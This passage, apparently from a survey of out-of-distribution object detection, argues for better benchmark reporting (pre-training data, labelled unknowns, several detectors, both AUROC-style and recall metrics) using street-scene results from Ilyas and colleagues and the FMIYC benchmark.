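To compare OOD scores, a benchmark should run them all on the same detector, with the same boxes and $t^*$. A method that retrains the detector changes the boxes, so it needs a separate entry with its own coverage and known-class accuracy.

Every entry should also list the data used for pre-training. For example, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street-Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street photos, then trained detectors to label these objects as unknown. They started one of the detectors, DINO-DETR, either from a backbone trained on the ImageNet classification data or from a complete detector trained on COCO.

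| Test set | Average precision, ImageNet start | Average precision, COCO start |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| RoadAnomaly | 12.4% | 27.0% |
| LostAndFound | 15.4% | 20.8% |

The two sets of runs appear to use the same painted images and ResNet-50 backbone. COCO pre-training more than doubled average precision for unknown objects on RoadAnomaly. Some of this gain may come from having seen similar objects before, and some from learning to draw better boxes. Either way, readers comparing methods could easily credit the wrong one if the pre-training data isn't reported.

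A benchmark should also report whether a detector was trained with labelled unknown objects. NAN-SPOT, the detector from Zhang, Lu and Betz, adds a small model that estimates whether a box contains any object, known or unknown. They trained this model on about 400 images with labels for both kinds. The four competitors were trained on COCO's ordinary labels, so NAN-SPOT's lead of 1.6 points on COCO-Open doesn't show that its basic approach is better.

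A general claim needs several detectors, preferably with different designs. Ilyas and colleagues found that adding painted images from BDD100K raised the average precision of Grounding DINO on RoadAnomaly from 11.1% to 19.1%, but lowered it from 29.0% to 27.2% for DINO-DETR with a larger backbone. Testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Testing more detectors mostly takes computing time, and only a modest amount for OOD scores that don't require retraining.

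### Reporting practice in 2026

Papers on OOD scores for detectors still lead with AUROC and FPR95, as Lee and colleagues did for PLUM in November 2026 and Görnhardt and colleagues did for SAM3-O2D2. Open-world detection papers still mostly use different metrics, though the two fields now share some methods. For example, *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (Heo, Park and Park, 2026) leads with unknown recall and known-class mAP, even though its method uses the same kind of energy score as VOS.

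A benchmark should report known-class mAP whenever training changes the detector, because it can show how much known-class accuracy a method loses to find more unknown objects. Known-class mAP is a poor guide to unknown recall, though. On COCO-Open, CAT and PROB differ by only 1.5 points in mAP, but PROB finds about four times as many unknown objects.

The street-scene results from Ilyas and colleagues show such a drawback. For their main results, they report average precision for both known and unknown objects, but not AUROC or FPR95. In the table, "painted objects" means that the training data included the artificial unknown objects.

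| Detector and training | Known-class mAP, NuImages | Unknown average precision, RoadObstacle | Unknown average precision, RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, original images | 54.5% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| Grounding DINO, painted objects | 47.5% | 50.4% | 19.1% |
| DINO-DETR with large backbone, painted objects | 40.1% | 54.0% | 29.0% |

After training with painted objects, Grounding DINO was much better at finding unknown objects, but its accuracy on known ones fell by seven points. Part of the change could come from the extra datasets in the second version. The table suggests a trade-off, although the paper says the strong known-class results don't come at the expense of awareness of unknown objects. DINO-DETR is the best of the three on unknown objects and the worst on known ones, so the right choice depends on the application.

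These results don't give a reliable unknown recall. In the main comparison, the average recall matches the average precision at IoU 0.5 to two decimal places in eight of nine cases, which is almost certainly a copying error.

FMIYC remains the clearest example of reporting both kinds of metric on the same detectors and images. Having both made it possible to trace low unknown recall to coverage, even where AUROC was nearly perfect. FMIYC's images and labels are public, so anyone proposing a new OOD score could report both kinds of metric without new annotation. They would mainly need to run their method on FMIYC's images and publish the counts.
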